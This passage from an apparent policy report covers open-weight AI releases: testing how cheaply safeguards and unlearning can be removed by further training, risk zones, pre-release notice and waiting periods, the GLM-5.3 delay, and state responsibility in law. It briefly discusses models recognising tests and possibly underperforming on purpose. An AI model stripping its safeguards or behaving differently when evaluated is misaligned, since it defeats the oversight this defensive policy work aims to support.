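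Experiments with people come closest to measuring marginal risk directly. Zhang describes a trial from March 2026 in which novices with access to several leading models were about four times as accurate on biosecurity questions as novices with ordinary internet search. That trial measured the effect of having AI at all. To assess a new release, the comparison group would need the open models that people can already download. Such trials take time, and their results depend a good deal on who takes part and how long they get, so a developer would need to plan one well before its release date.

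### How durable the safeguards are

The safety gap is the difference in dangerous ability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. Dombrowski and colleagues published the Safety Gap Toolkit in July 2025 to measure it. Tse and colleagues cite this work as evidence that the gap widens as models get larger. A developer therefore can't test a small version and assume the result holds for a large one. It should also estimate the gap before training, when it can still change its plans.

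#### Safeguards added after training

Most safeguards are added by training a finished model further, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests or tries to make it forget dangerous knowledge (unlearning). Inventors of these defences often report that the defences withstand further training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attacked them, the best held for only several hundred training steps and many for only dozens. One step can use several examples, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the defences have plainly tended to be weaker than their inventors reported. Those that held longer usually made the model less knowledgeable or less fluent. Tse and colleagues cite work in which researchers broke leading unlearning methods with as few as ten training examples, which suggests that these methods had hidden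 the knowledge instead of removing it.

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi and colleagues, 2024) examines why durability tests mislead. Casper and colleagues cite it for two of the reasons. First, the result of a simulated attack can depend heavily on its technical settings, so a tester who chooses poor ones will think the defence is strong. Second, a defence that withstands one kind of alteration may fail against another. Most research has focused on further training, but people can also compress a model, edit it directly or merge it with another. Casper and colleagues found that nobody had yet tested the hardened models thoroughly against these other alterations.

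#### Leaving knowledge out

A developer can also remove dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues tried this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by filtering out text related to biological threats before training. Their models resisted thousands of steps of harmful further training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training, but it also removed many harmless documents. Tse and colleagues call filtering one of the most durable defences. Casper and colleagues say roughly the same, but their paper is not an independent endorsement, because Casper and O'Brien worked on both it and *Deep Ignorance*.

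The gpt-oss results are less encouraging. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology from the training data and roughly halved several biological datasets. It then compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose training data had not been cut in this way. The two performed about equally on biology. OpenAI concluded that filtering had brought no easy gains in safety, but also that an adversary might gain little by putting the missing material back. Casper and colleagues think the details of the filtering probably explain the different results, but say that developers publish too little about their filters for anyone to be sure.

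Filtering seems to work better for a whole field of science than for a narrow topic or for a tendency such as rudeness. It may be a poor fit for cybersecurity, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. It also doesn't stop a model from using information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when given the relevant textbook or paper. An assessor should therefore test a filtered model both with and without documents and search tools.

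#### Cost instead of steps

A defence that withstands thousands of training steps may still be weak, since Casper and colleagues point out that running that many steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars. Collecting suitable training data might be a bigger obstacle, though they say nobody knows how big. Assessors should therefore report durability as the money, expertise and time a specified adversary would need, and say who tried to remove the safeguards. Until outsiders have tried, it is reasonable to assume that a professional team can remove refusals cheaply, and to rely on filtering only in the fields where somebody has tested it.

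### Green, yellow and red

Tse and colleagues turn the results into a decision with three zones:

| Zone | What the assessment found | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even from uncensored or maliciously altered copies | Publish the weights with documentation, and follow their effects through whatever feedback is available |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only if the developer and the hosting platforms take further precautions | Restrict access or widen it in stages, for example to vetted researchers, for approved uses, or through a hosted service |
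| Red | The model crosses a red line for a particular harm, such as cyberattacks or biological threats | Suspend or postpone the release and assess again |

The green zone is stricter than it looks because altered copies of a model count when deciding whether it qualifies. A model that is acceptable only while its safeguards hold doesn't qualify, and those safeguards may not hold for long, given the evidence about their durability.

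Yellow is harder to apply because publication ends the customer checks and filters that can contain a moderate risk on a hosted model. If a yellow model goes through every stage to public download, the final stage carries the full risk unless the developer has learned something reassuring in the earlier ones. A sensible rule would require a new decision before that final stage. Özcan and colleagues' tiers include a similar middle tier, but they allow a model to stay there permanently.

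To place a model in a zone, Tse and colleagues look at where people might run it, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society could absorb the harm. They call for an overall judgment and don't score each factor. This is realistic, but it means two honest assessors could put the same model in different zones, and a developer under commercial pressure could persuade itself that its model belongs in the green zone. Putting gpt-oss in that zone, for instance, would require judging that a small addition to open biological capability is broadly acceptable. OpenAI in effect made that judgment, which its tests alone couldn't settle.

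The framework also leaves out how openness might worsen a loss of control over AI, because its authors found no substantial evidence that it does. They plan to add this if evidence appears. After the attack on Hugging Face, an assessor might prefer to test for this risk anyway.

### Recording the result

Tse and colleagues say that estimates of remaining risk are less certain for open weights than for hosted models, and that developers' reports should reflect this. A rating of "low risk" alone leaves out the uncertainty. Here is an invented example of a better statement: "Four engineers spent six weeks and $800,000 altering the model. Its score rose from 31 to 46, against 50 for an expert, and was still rising when they stopped." An official who reads this learns that 46 is a minimum and that a longer attempt might have reached 50.

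The record should also identify the exact version tested. OpenAI reported that it ran its experiments on a near-final version of gpt-oss and that the final version had similar capabilities. The record should give the dates of the models used for comparison, describe the attempts that failed, and list the harms nobody examined.

The developer should write down its thresholds and the adversary it assumes before testing starts. Zhang compares this to the analysis plans that medical researchers file before a trial, which make it harder to change the question after seeing the results. METR would prefer developers to publish their thresholds and not adjust them for each new model. As a compromise, it suggests sharing any updated thresholds with the public or outside reviewers before an evaluation begins.

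Some findings could help an attacker. OpenAI described its method only in outline and didn't release the altered weights, which seems a reasonable compromise. A developer could put the results in the public report and the sensitive details in a confidential annex for the government.

### What an assessment can't show

David Krueger, a machine learning professor at Mila, a Canadian research institute, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. That month Anthropic admitted that, even after extensive testing, it couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 could help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* reports both statements. If a company with full control of a hosted model can't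 rule this out, an open-weight developer is unlikely to do better.

An assessment can also become outdated, because the tools used with a model improve even though its weights stay the same. Casper and colleagues cite research in which a little further training and longer reasoning raised a model's performance well above its advertised ability. OpenAI tried using more computing power by having many copies of the model vote on each answer and found no improvement, but this rules out only one technique as it stood in 2025. AISI has found that models succeed at more cyber tasks when testers let them generate more text, so assessments with tight limits on text have probably underrated them. Assessors can't test methods that don't exist yet, but they can leave a margin below the threshold and set a date for reassessment.

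A model might also behave differently because it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) reports experiments on 15 open-weight models. The researchers gave each model pairs of prompts, one resembling ordinary use and the other a test, and compared its internal activity. They found signs that the models told the two apart, and these signs grew steadily stronger with model size. This is a reason to be cautious about test results, particularly for the largest models, although it doesn't show that the models act on the distinction. Training a model to comply removes its ordinary refusals, but wouldn't necessarily reveal that it is performing badly on purpose. People who hold the weights can search inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, which users of a hosted model cannot do.

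Finally, testing a model doesn't measure how prepared other people are for it. Tse and colleagues treat a society's ability to withstand harm as part of the threshold, so the same model could be tolerable in one country and not in another. They mention defences such as AI-assisted threat detection and compulsory checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA. A developer may know how common these defences are at home, but its weights will also reach countries where they are rare. The developer can't judge those countries' readiness from its own laboratory, and their governments may know much more about it.

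### Who should do the work

The developer is best placed to alter the model for testing, since it has the training tools and knows what is in the training data. But it also wants to publish the model, so an outsider should check the results. Who the outsider is matters less than how much access they get. Tse and colleagues say that auditors of open-weight models need access to the weights and the model's internal states, because people who can only send the model questions can't reproduce the alterations an attacker would make.

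The auditors also need permission to train the model further, enough computing power to do so, a description of the training data and filters, and the developer's own results, including the failures. They could work on the developer's premises or in a secure facility to reduce the risk of a leak, but they should be free to publish their conclusions after removing anything hazardous.

Government testers, if they have the staff, can contribute intelligence about real adversaries that is unavailable to any company. In a workable division of labour, the developer would make the alterations, an independent group would repeat the most important ones, and a government body would examine the conclusions. Smaller laboratories may not be able to afford a million-dollar experiment, so a shared testing service would be more realistic for them.

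Officials who receive an assessment often won't have time to repeat it, but they can look for signs that it is poor:

- It reports refusal rates and nothing about altered copies.
- It describes the adversary as "sophisticated" or "low-resource" without giving a budget, skills or a time limit.
- The testers tried one kind of alteration with one set of technical settings, or stopped while the scores were still rising.
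- The evidence that the safeguards are durable comes only from the people who designed them.
- The comparison uses models that are a year old, or treats a rival's refusals as a lack of ability.
- The developer chose its threshold after seeing the results, or won't disclose it to its reviewers.
- The reviewers had only a few days, or only a hosted version of the model.

A single one of these signs doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, and the gpt-oss study itself has a version of at least one. An official can use the signs to decide what to ask the developer, who can answer some of the questions in an afternoon. If nobody has tested an altered copy of the model, testing one will take weeks.

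## The notice and the waiting period

By the time a developer has altered its model and written up the results, it knows more about the coming release than anyone else. The notice gives others the information they need to prepare, and the waiting period gives them time to do so. Neither changes the weights, so any benefit comes from what software maintainers, hospitals and governments do before the upload. A good notice therefore lets them start work on the day they receive it.

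### What the notice should contain

A two-page notice is probably enough if the full assessment is attached. The developer of Cedar, the last of the three invented releases, might fill it in as follows.

| Item | Invented entry for Cedar |
|---|---|
| Model and base | Cedar and Cedar Small, both made by further training of Birch, which another company published in June |
| Planned date | Hosted access from 1 September, weights no earlier than 30 September |
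| Form and licence | Full weights of both versions on two hosting platforms; anyone may use, alter and sell them |
| Worst-case results | 66 out of 100 on the hospital-network test with safeguards removed, against 62 for the best public model; the score was still rising when testing stopped |
| Remaining risks | A small gang could break into a poorly defended hospital somewhat faster; nobody has tested an altered copy on biology |
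| Testers | Company staff for six weeks; one outside laboratory, with access to the weights, for ten days |
| Contact | An engineer who can answer questions, and an executive who can postpone the upload |

Developers already publish much of this information, though rarely all of it and rarely before they upload the weights. Thinking Machines named the four outside groups that tested Inkling: Scale AI for general misuse, Handshake AI for harm to vulnerable users, FAR.AI for weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research for scheming and sabotage. That would fill the testers' row well, but Thinking Machines published it after releasing the weights.

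Naming the base model in the notice can save officials weeks. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same base as GLM-5.2, which the American testing centre had already assessed. An official who knew this could have started from that assessment and checked only what the further training had added.

A notice should also list every version the developer plans to publish. Z.ai released a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, at about the same time as GLM-5.3, and by 2 September people had downloaded Flash more than four times as often. Z.ai's page for the larger model gives no cyber scores for Flash. Officials who prepared only for the larger model would have missed the one that people downloaded more.

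### What to keep confidential

The developer can publish the model's name, release date, licence and a general description of the risks. A confidential annex should hold the details that would save an attacker work, such as the training data used to remove the model's refusals, its most dangerous answers, and any unfixed software flaws. The annex should also list the people who have copies of the weights.

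Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, has followed a similar practice since July 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw to a software maker, it publishes the product's name and the date its deadline expires, but no technical details. This lets users know that a patch is coming without giving attackers much help in finding the flaw.

Even a short public notice carries some risk, because thieves can learn from it that a valuable file exists and that the developer still has the only copies. A thief who expects the file to be free in two weeks has little reason to steal it, except to get a head start. The incentive grows with the length of the wait and is largest if the developer decides after a bad result never to publish, because stealing a copy would then be the only way to get the model. The developer should therefore protect the weights during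 the wait as carefully as if it meant to keep them closed, and give copies only to recipients who will test them.

Attackers can also use the date. Criminals who know that a strong hacking model will appear on 30 September can rent hardware and draw up a list of targets. Defenders benefit from the same information where they can fix something in time. If nobody is working on a fix, a public description of the weakness mostly helps attackers, so it belongs in the annex.

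An intelligence service that receives a list of unfixed flaws may prefer to exploit them rather than have them fixed. The developer can reduce this risk by reporting each flaw directly to the people who maintain the software, and giving the government only the number of flaws, the kinds of software affected and a timetable.

### What the wait is for

Nobody can correct the weights after publication, so the useful work during the waiting period is protecting the systems the model might be used against. Software maintainers can run the model on their own code and fix what it finds. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check whether their screening would catch orders that the model helps people design, and banks can run a similar check on their fraud detection. National cybersecurity centres can warn the operators of vulnerable systems, and hospitals can test their backups and schedule enough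 on-call staff for the week of the release.

Most of this requires access to the model, so a developer will usually have to open it in stages. Thinking Machines assigns each stage a purpose:

- Defenders get early hosted access to find weaknesses and patch them.
- Vetted defenders get to fine-tune the model, so that they can build tools that detect attacks.
- Vetted safety researchers can examine the model's internals.
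- The public gets monitored access, which shows how people try to misuse the model while the developer can still respond.

The company doesn't think the stages must end with publication. It admits it hasn't yet settled what evidence should allow a model to move to the next stage, or what should hold it back.

Governments can also take part in staging. In June 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and approved access customer by customer, according to Stan’s *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (2026). Because GPT-5.6 is a closed model, OpenAI could withdraw a customer’s access if approving it proved to be a mistake, whereas the last stage of an open release can’t be undone.

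#### GPT-2 in 2019

OpenAI tried the method on open weights seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but at first published only a version less than a tenth that size because it feared misuse, such as fake news and spam. It released a larger version in May, another in August and the full model in November. Between releases, universities studied how convincing people found the text and whether extremists could adapt the model. OpenAI also built a detector for GPT-2's output. In November it reported seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

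Many researchers thought OpenAI's caution was excessive, and by later standards GPT-2 was a weak model. The episode still shows how a staged release can give a developer evidence it wouldn't otherwise have, and how the developer can lose control of the timing. In August 2019 two graduate students at Brown University published their own version of the full model, about six months after OpenAI's announcement and more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

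### The comparison with software flaws

Computer security researchers have long delayed publication deliberately. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, someone who finds a flaw in a program tells its maker privately. The two agree on an embargo, the maker writes a patch, and then they publish. Project Zero made 90 days the customary limit. If the maker patches the flaw in time, Project Zero normally waits another 30 days before publishing the technical details, to give users time to install the patch. It allows only seven days if attackers are already using the flaw.

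AI developers also follow the practice when their models find flaws. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that its agents discover in other people's open-source and commercial software.

The 90-day deadline in vulnerability disclosure prevents software makers from leaving a flaw unfixed indefinitely. A waiting period for weights could use a deadline for a similar reason, since defenders tend to work faster when they know the date. But a disclosure usually gives one maker one flaw to fix, while a frontier model may expose thousands of flaws in hundreds of programs. Ninety days may be far too short for all the maintainers together, even if it is enough for each one. Some of what the model helps people do also can't be patched.

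Maintainers were already struggling in the spring of 2026. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026), who coordinates vulnerability reports for large open-source projects, describes their processes as "bursting at the seams" under the flood of reports. These projects keep flaws secret for at most 90 days. In the same discussion, Jacob Bachmeyer argued that people should treat any flaw found by a language model as already public, because someone else who asks a similar question will get a similar answer. Lang (2026), an engineer at Red Hat, quoted this argument and offered further evidence for it. Coopersmith (2026), of Oracle, pointed to maintainers of the Linux kernel and several DNS servers who seemed to agree that embargoes on such flaws have little point.

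If Bachmeyer is right, a waiting period helps defenders mainly while few people can use the model. Once a developer opens hosted access to everyone, attackers can look for the same flaws as defenders, unless the service stops them. A rule that counts days of restricted and general access equally would therefore let a developer fill most of the waiting period with general access, which helps defenders less.

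### Whether closed models already give notice

One could argue that a formal notice is unnecessary because closed models show months ahead what open ones will be able to do. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the capability lag between the best closed models and the best open ones as time for defenders to prepare. It estimates the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

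The lower figure comes from the 70 short tasks on which GLM-5.2 roughly matched Claude Opus 4.6. The higher figure comes mainly from a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far in that attack as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second comparison weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also didn't try hard to get the best performance from the open models, so its results may slightly overstate the lag.

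Epoch AI puts the average lag in general ability at four months in 2026, compared with three months in its earlier estimate, so the lag hasn't shrunk on that measure. AISI's figures suggest that open models may be catching up in hacking, but Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months in October, which doesn't continue that trend. The two organisations use different tests. AISI also warned that its result didn't predict whether open models would soon match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April.

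The lag between closed and open-weight models helps a government decide what to prepare for, but it doesn't give a release date or identify the developers involved. Defenders can learn from a closed model only if its developer grants them access. Anthropic restricts Mythos, which has no cybersecurity safeguards, to vetted organisations. A small software project outside that group might know the model exists but have no way to test its code against it.

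The lag also measures only when an open model reaches a given level of skill, but attackers care about price too. In AISI's tests, a long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker willing to fail often could run it around 70 times for the price of one Claude run.

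#### Why the warning shrinks

Suppose a closed model appears with a new ability to find flaws, and defenders begin to prepare that day. They need 22 days to assess it, which is how long CAISI (2026), the American testing centre, took to finish assessing GLM-5.2 after the weights came out on 16 June. Maintainers then need 90 days to fix the flaws, for a total of 112 days.

- With a lag of seven months, or about 210 days, defenders finish 98 days before an open model catches up.
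- With a lag of four months, or about 120 days, they finish with 8 days to spare.
- With a lag of three months, or about 90 days, they are 22 days late.

The work takes the same time however short the lag is, so the margin disappears well before open models catch up with closed ones. It can also disappear in one field before others. Z.ai reported a slightly higher score for GLM-5.3 on one cybersecurity test than for the best closed models it listed, so closed models' scores on that test had provided no warning. Formal notice becomes more valuable as the margin shrinks, because the developer knows its release date whatever the lag is.

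### GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3 is the best available example of a developer announcing an open-weight release and then delaying it for safety reasons. On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its security controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). An analyst told Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for such a delay before.

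The model's hacking ability caused the delay. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, cyber capability "developed faster than we expected" during further training. A notice filed when Z.ai trained the base model would therefore not have covered the new risk, which the company itself apparently recognised only late in development.

#### The scores

All the figures in this table come from Z.ai. Fable 5 is a closed model from Anthropic.

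| Test | What the model has to do | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | Trigger a known bug; 1,507 tasks | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| ExploitBench | Turn a bug in Chrome's JavaScript engine into an attack; 41 bugs | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| ExploitGym, two-hour budget | Build working attacks; 869 tasks | 29 tasks | 105 tasks | 181 tasks |
| ExploitGym, six-hour budget | The same | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks |

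GLM-5.3 leads Fable 5 on CyberGym by less than one percentage point. The Italian IT firm noze explains in *GLM-5.3* (2026) that the agent must produce an input that triggers a known bug, so the test doesn't measure whether a model can discover new ones. The score also depends heavily on how much the agent is told about the bug in advance. One older model scored 3% with the least information and 17% with the most, and Z.ai's card doesn't state which level the company used.

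The larger change from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 is in building attacks. GLM-5.3 completed more than three times as many ExploitGym tasks, but still only 12% of them in the two-hour test. Z.ai adjusted the time budgets for how fast each model generates text, so the two hours are not actual elapsed time. Fable 5 remained well ahead.

No outside body seems to have confirmed the exact scores. CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests* said on the day of the announcement that nobody had independently verified them, and GLM-5.3 wasn't on CyberGym's public leaderboard four days later. British and American government testers had measured GLM-5.2 at 24% on ExploitBench and Kimi K3 at 32%, which matches Z.ai's figures for those two models. The match supports the baseline more than GLM-5.3's reported improvement. It is also weaker evidence than it might appear, because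 Z.ai's notes on this test describe only how it ran GLM-5.3, and it may have taken the other scores from published results.

Epoch partly confirmed this in October, when it ranked GLM-5.3 first among open models on its own cyber index, but the weights had been public for seven weeks by then. Other outside evidence concerns general programming. KrASIA reported that GLM-5.3 ranked second, behind Fable 5, on FrontierSWE, a test of difficult software projects.

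#### The vulnerabilities

Z.ai also opened a public ledger of software flaws that it said its models and partners had found. On the day of the announcement, the ledger listed 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. My Big Plunge's *China’s Z.ai Drops GLM-5.3 And Its Cybersecurity Gains Are Raising Eyebrows* reports that Z.ai had disclosed 53 of them, which left 2,383, or 98%, under embargo. The number disclosed was still 53 when noze read the ledger on 18 August.

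The total comes from Z.ai and covers more than GLM-5.3. Axios credits the findings to the company's GLM models in general. noze found that one security firm, Clouditera, had submitted 56% of them, and that university laboratories and other companies had submitted many of the rest. Z.ai says experts reviewed the findings and removed duplicates. Axios and noze count more than 1,000 as critical or high severity, while My Big Plunge calls the same group medium to high.

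A project may quietly patch an embargoed flaw before anyone announces it, and nobody outside the programme can tell how many of the 2,383 had patches when the weights came out. If Z.ai had reported the last of them on 14 August and allowed the customary 90 days, that embargo would have run until 12 November, 76 days after the planned end of the wait. People who downloaded GLM-5.3 in the meantime could plausibly have used it to find some of the same flaws.

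Checking such reports takes skilled people a long time. CyberGym reports that AI agents searching for new flaws produced 759 crashes across 60 projects. According to noze, people sorted these crashes by hand and found nine distinct flaws that nobody had known about. Z.ai says it had already done this kind of sorting, which should have spared maintainers much work, but they still had to write, test and distribute the patches.

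#### The two weeks and the release

During the wait, selected security partners had access to the model in controlled environments, according to Axios. My Big Plunge says it was also available through Z.ai's programming products and API from the first day. Both accounts are probably right, since CNA reports that Z.ai planned to limit the most sensitive cyber functions to verified users. The company also started Open Source Shield, a programme to audit selected projects and give their maintainers access to a model for defensive work.

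Most sources, including Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026), give 28 August as the release date. Cornelißen also reports that the company Unsloth began offering compressed copies the same day. A follow-up post by noze, also titled *GLM-5.3*, dates the release to 25 August. A three-day difference matters when the whole wait is two weeks, so a rule should define the moment of publication, for example as the first time anyone could download the files without special permission. By 2 September, people had downloaded GLM-5.3 about 94,000 times.

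Cornelißen concludes that outsiders can't judge what the two weeks achieved. The model card repeats the cyber scores from the announcement but gives no results from the safety tests. Either the extra work left the model's hacking ability intact, or Z.ai didn't publish new measurements. Some of the promised protections, such as monitoring and verified access, work only on Z.ai's own service. Others, such as training the model to refuse, are part of the released weights, so users can remove them. Any lasting benefit from the delay probably came from the patches that maintainers finished and what the security partners learned.

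Z.ai deserves some credit for giving a reason, a date and early access, though no known rule required them. But the announcement did not include the worst-case results or describe the remaining risks, and the fixed date gave defenders little time.

### How long the wait should be

There is no good experiment on how long a waiting period should be, so the entries below are estimates, based where possible on how long similar work has taken.

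| Wait | What defenders can probably finish | What they probably can't |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | A first test through hosted access, warnings to key operators, staffing for release week | A full government assessment, or patches for more than the most urgent flaws |
| 30 days | A full assessment, with about a week to act on it | Patches for a large set of flaws |
| 90 days | Patches for most flaws known at the start, if maintainers can keep up, and new screening rules | Installation on slow-moving systems such as hospital equipment |
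| Four months | An assessment followed by a full 90-day embargo | Much more than that, since only about a week remains |
| Six months | Replies from other governments, emergency exercises, and installation on many slower systems | Replacement of old equipment that nobody can patch |

The case of Kimi K3 shows what testers can do in less than 14 days. The British and American institutes published a joint assessment, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), on 23 July, a week after Moonshot opened hosted access and four days before it uploaded the weights. They found that the model performed well below the best closed models. It never achieved full control of a target on ExploitBench's 41 bugs, whereas the strongest models did so on an average of 20. But in one attempt out of ten it completed an entire simulated attack on a company network, and its safeguards didn't prevent the attempts.

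The testers called the assessment preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements had limited which tests they could run, and they based their estimate of overall cyber ability on one benchmark. A week was long enough to learn that Kimi K3 wasn't the world's most dangerous model, which is useful, but too short for a thorough assessment. CAISI took 22 days to assess GLM-5.2, even though it had the weights.

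A month would have covered that assessment, and it is the most that the voluntary American review allows. Six months is the time that the 2001 articles on cross-border harm give other states to reply, but those articles were written with mills and dams in mind, and AI models become outdated much faster. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 just 59 days after releasing GLM-5.2. If it had held GLM-5.2 back for 90 days from its actual release date, the weights would have come out on 14 September, a month after the GLM-5.3 announcement.

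Longer waits also disadvantage the people who need open models. A model that trails the closed frontier by four months would trail it by about eight months after a four-month wait. Defenders would have more time, but many of them rely on open models too, as Hugging Face did after the July attack.

A default of 30 days seems reasonable for releases that need notice, provided that officials receive the assessment at the start. They could ask for up to 90 days if the assessment identifies specific work that can be finished in that time, such as patches already in progress. A wait of four or six months would be hard to justify for a typical frontier release. It might make sense for a model that enables a new kind of attack, but the developer of such a model should probably consider whether to release it at all.

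### How a waiting period fails

A notice filed on the day a developer opens hosted access to everyone is too late to be of use, because attackers and defenders start at the same time. A notice can also arrive on time but contain almost nothing. Under a badly written rule, a date and a link to favourable benchmarks would be enough. The simplest remedy is to start the waiting period only when the recipient has a complete notice, including the tests on altered copies. The recipient should have to say within a few days whether anything is missing. Otherwise, it could delay a release by not replying.

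A complete notice achieves little if nobody is ready to act on it. The maintainers Stanley describes couldn't keep up with reports in April, and a longer embargo wouldn't give them more staff. Governments have the same problem when a notice goes to an office that has no testers or can't share it with hospitals. Before a rule takes effect, officials should know who will read the notice, who will test the model and who will pass on warnings. Paying maintainers to fix flaws might do more good than adding a month to the wait.

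The developer can also treat the date as fixed regardless of what anyone finds. Z.ai announced that the weights would follow in two weeks, and they did. It doesn't appear to have publicly specified a result that would have stopped the release. Moonshot also kept to its date, which was easier to defend because government testers had found Kimi K3 well behind the frontier. Both developers had told customers when to expect the weights, so a postponement would have been embarrassing.

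A developer can make postponement easier by announcing a date together with the conditions for keeping it. For Cedar, the notice might read: "We will publish on 30 September unless an altered copy scores above 70 or there are still more than ten unpatched critical flaws. In either case we will wait another 30 days and report what has changed." Under a pure notice rule, officials couldn't force the developer to keep this promise, but they and its customers could see whether it did.

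## Releases by companies, collectives, leakers and anonymous uploaders

The notice for Cedar depends on its developer having an office, a release plan and customers it wants to keep. But volunteers with no office can also publish weights, and so can a thief who wants to stay hidden. The Cartagena Protocol binds only its member states, and the 2001 articles, which never became a treaty, are also addressed to states. Neither directly requires a developer, a volunteer or a thief to notify another government. An international notice procedure therefore has to establish when a state is responsible for private conduct and what should happen after a release that nobody could have announced.

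### When a state answers for private conduct

A state isn't normally responsible for what private people do merely because they live on its territory. The International Law Commission listed the exceptions in its separate articles on state responsibility, also from 2001. A private act is attributed to the state, meaning it counts as the state's own, if the person exercised governmental powers or acted on the state's instructions or under its control, or if the state later adopts the act. After students seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, the International Court of Justice held that Iran had made the occupation its own act by approving it and deciding to continue it.

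Few releases would pass any of these tests. Xi Jinping's speech in favour of open source was not an instruction to Moonshot to publish Kimi K3, and a subsidy doesn't amount to control. A release by a ministry's own laboratory would be different, because the laboratory is part of the state. Even then, another government would have to show that the release broke a rule, and no treaty forbids publishing weights.

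Due diligence is more useful here because it concerns what the government itself failed to do. The International Law Commission cites the Trail Smelter arbitration, in which fumes from a privately owned Canadian smelter damaged land in Washington State. The tribunal held that Canada had a duty "to see to it" that the smelter's conduct conformed to Canada's obligations. The Commission also cites the 1986 Rhine pollution by the chemical company Sandoz, after which the Swiss government acknowledged that it had not regulated its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

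A state can meet this standard without running the activity itself. Under the commentary to Article 5, a state whose companies do hazardous work must create and apply a suitable regulatory framework, which usually includes some form of inspection. It must also keep trying to identify risky activities. As written, the articles probably don't cover model weights. If they did, a government that never asked its laboratories what they were about to publish would have difficulty showing that it had been diligent.

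### The model from space law

Article VI of the 1967 *Outer Space Treaty* requires more of states than due diligence. States bear "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", whether a government agency or a private body carries them out. Private activities also "require authorization and continuing supervision" by the appropriate state. If a company's satellite breaks the treaty's rules, the state is responsible even without proof that the government ordered the launch or was careless about it. According to a summary by the UN's space office, UNOOSA, the treaty also makes states liable for damage caused by their space objects.

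States accepted this as a compromise. In 1962 the Soviet Union proposed that only states should operate in space. The United States, where AT&T had just built the communications satellite Telstar, wanted companies to be allowed too. Article VI allowed them, provided a state took responsibility for their activities. A commentary in SpaceNews similarly interprets the article as giving states a right to allow private activity under supervision. It compares this to a driving licence, which a state can revoke, but only after due process.

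The circumstances also made the bargain easy to accept. By the time the treaty opened for signature, only three countries had launched a satellite on their own rockets. Rockets are hard to hide, and governments already controlled them because they resemble missiles. There was hardly any private space industry to object.

Like rocket launches, frontier training costs so much that governments can mostly work out who is doing it. But nobody can see a release coming as they can a rocket on a launch pad, and "continuing supervision" would end once the weights were uploaded. Open weights also have a large industry behind them already, which would fight a rule requiring authorisation.

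A treaty could borrow the Outer Space Treaty's rule that states are responsible for private activities, without its requirement that states authorize them. Each state would be responsible if one of its developers, whether a public body, company or individual, failed to give notice, but it wouldn't have to approve the release. If a company published without notice, its state would have broken its own obligation, and other governments could complain without showing that the release harmed anyone. States would have less reason to accept this new rule than they had to accept the space rule in 1967, because the earlier agreement secured companies' access to space, which they might otherwise have lost, while AI developers can already publish.

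### How far a duty reaches each kind of releaser

#### A large company with a known home state

Meta, Mistral, Moonshot and Z.ai all have registered offices, bank accounts and managers whom officials can contact, so their home governments could easily enforce a duty to give notice before a release. The difficulty is political, since a government that hopes its companies will win the open-weight market may not want to slow them down or share their plans with rivals.

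#### A company spread over several states

Suppose a company is registered in Singapore, has researchers in Paris and Beijing and chips in Malaysia, and uploads a model to an American platform. The 2001 articles give priority to the state on whose territory the activity happens, but this activity happens in five countries. When several states have jurisdiction, the International Law Commission expects each to comply on its own and, where appropriate, together with the others. In practice, each state may well assume that another is dealing with it.

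Ships on the high seas pose a similar problem, which the law solves by making the flag state responsible. The state where an AI company is registered could likewise be responsible for it, but companies could choose a state that demands little of them, as shipowners often do. It would be safer to send the notice to the state where the people who decide on the release work, with copies to the states where the company is registered and the model was trained. The company could then avoid the duty only by moving its management, which is harder than registering in another country.

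#### A research collective

BigScience, which Hugging Face coordinated, brought together more than a thousand researchers from dozens of countries. In 2022 it published BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. It trained the model on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris, so the French authorities could have made advance notice of the release a condition of using the machine. Giving notice would have taken the project almost no extra work, because it worked in public and shared its logs during training.

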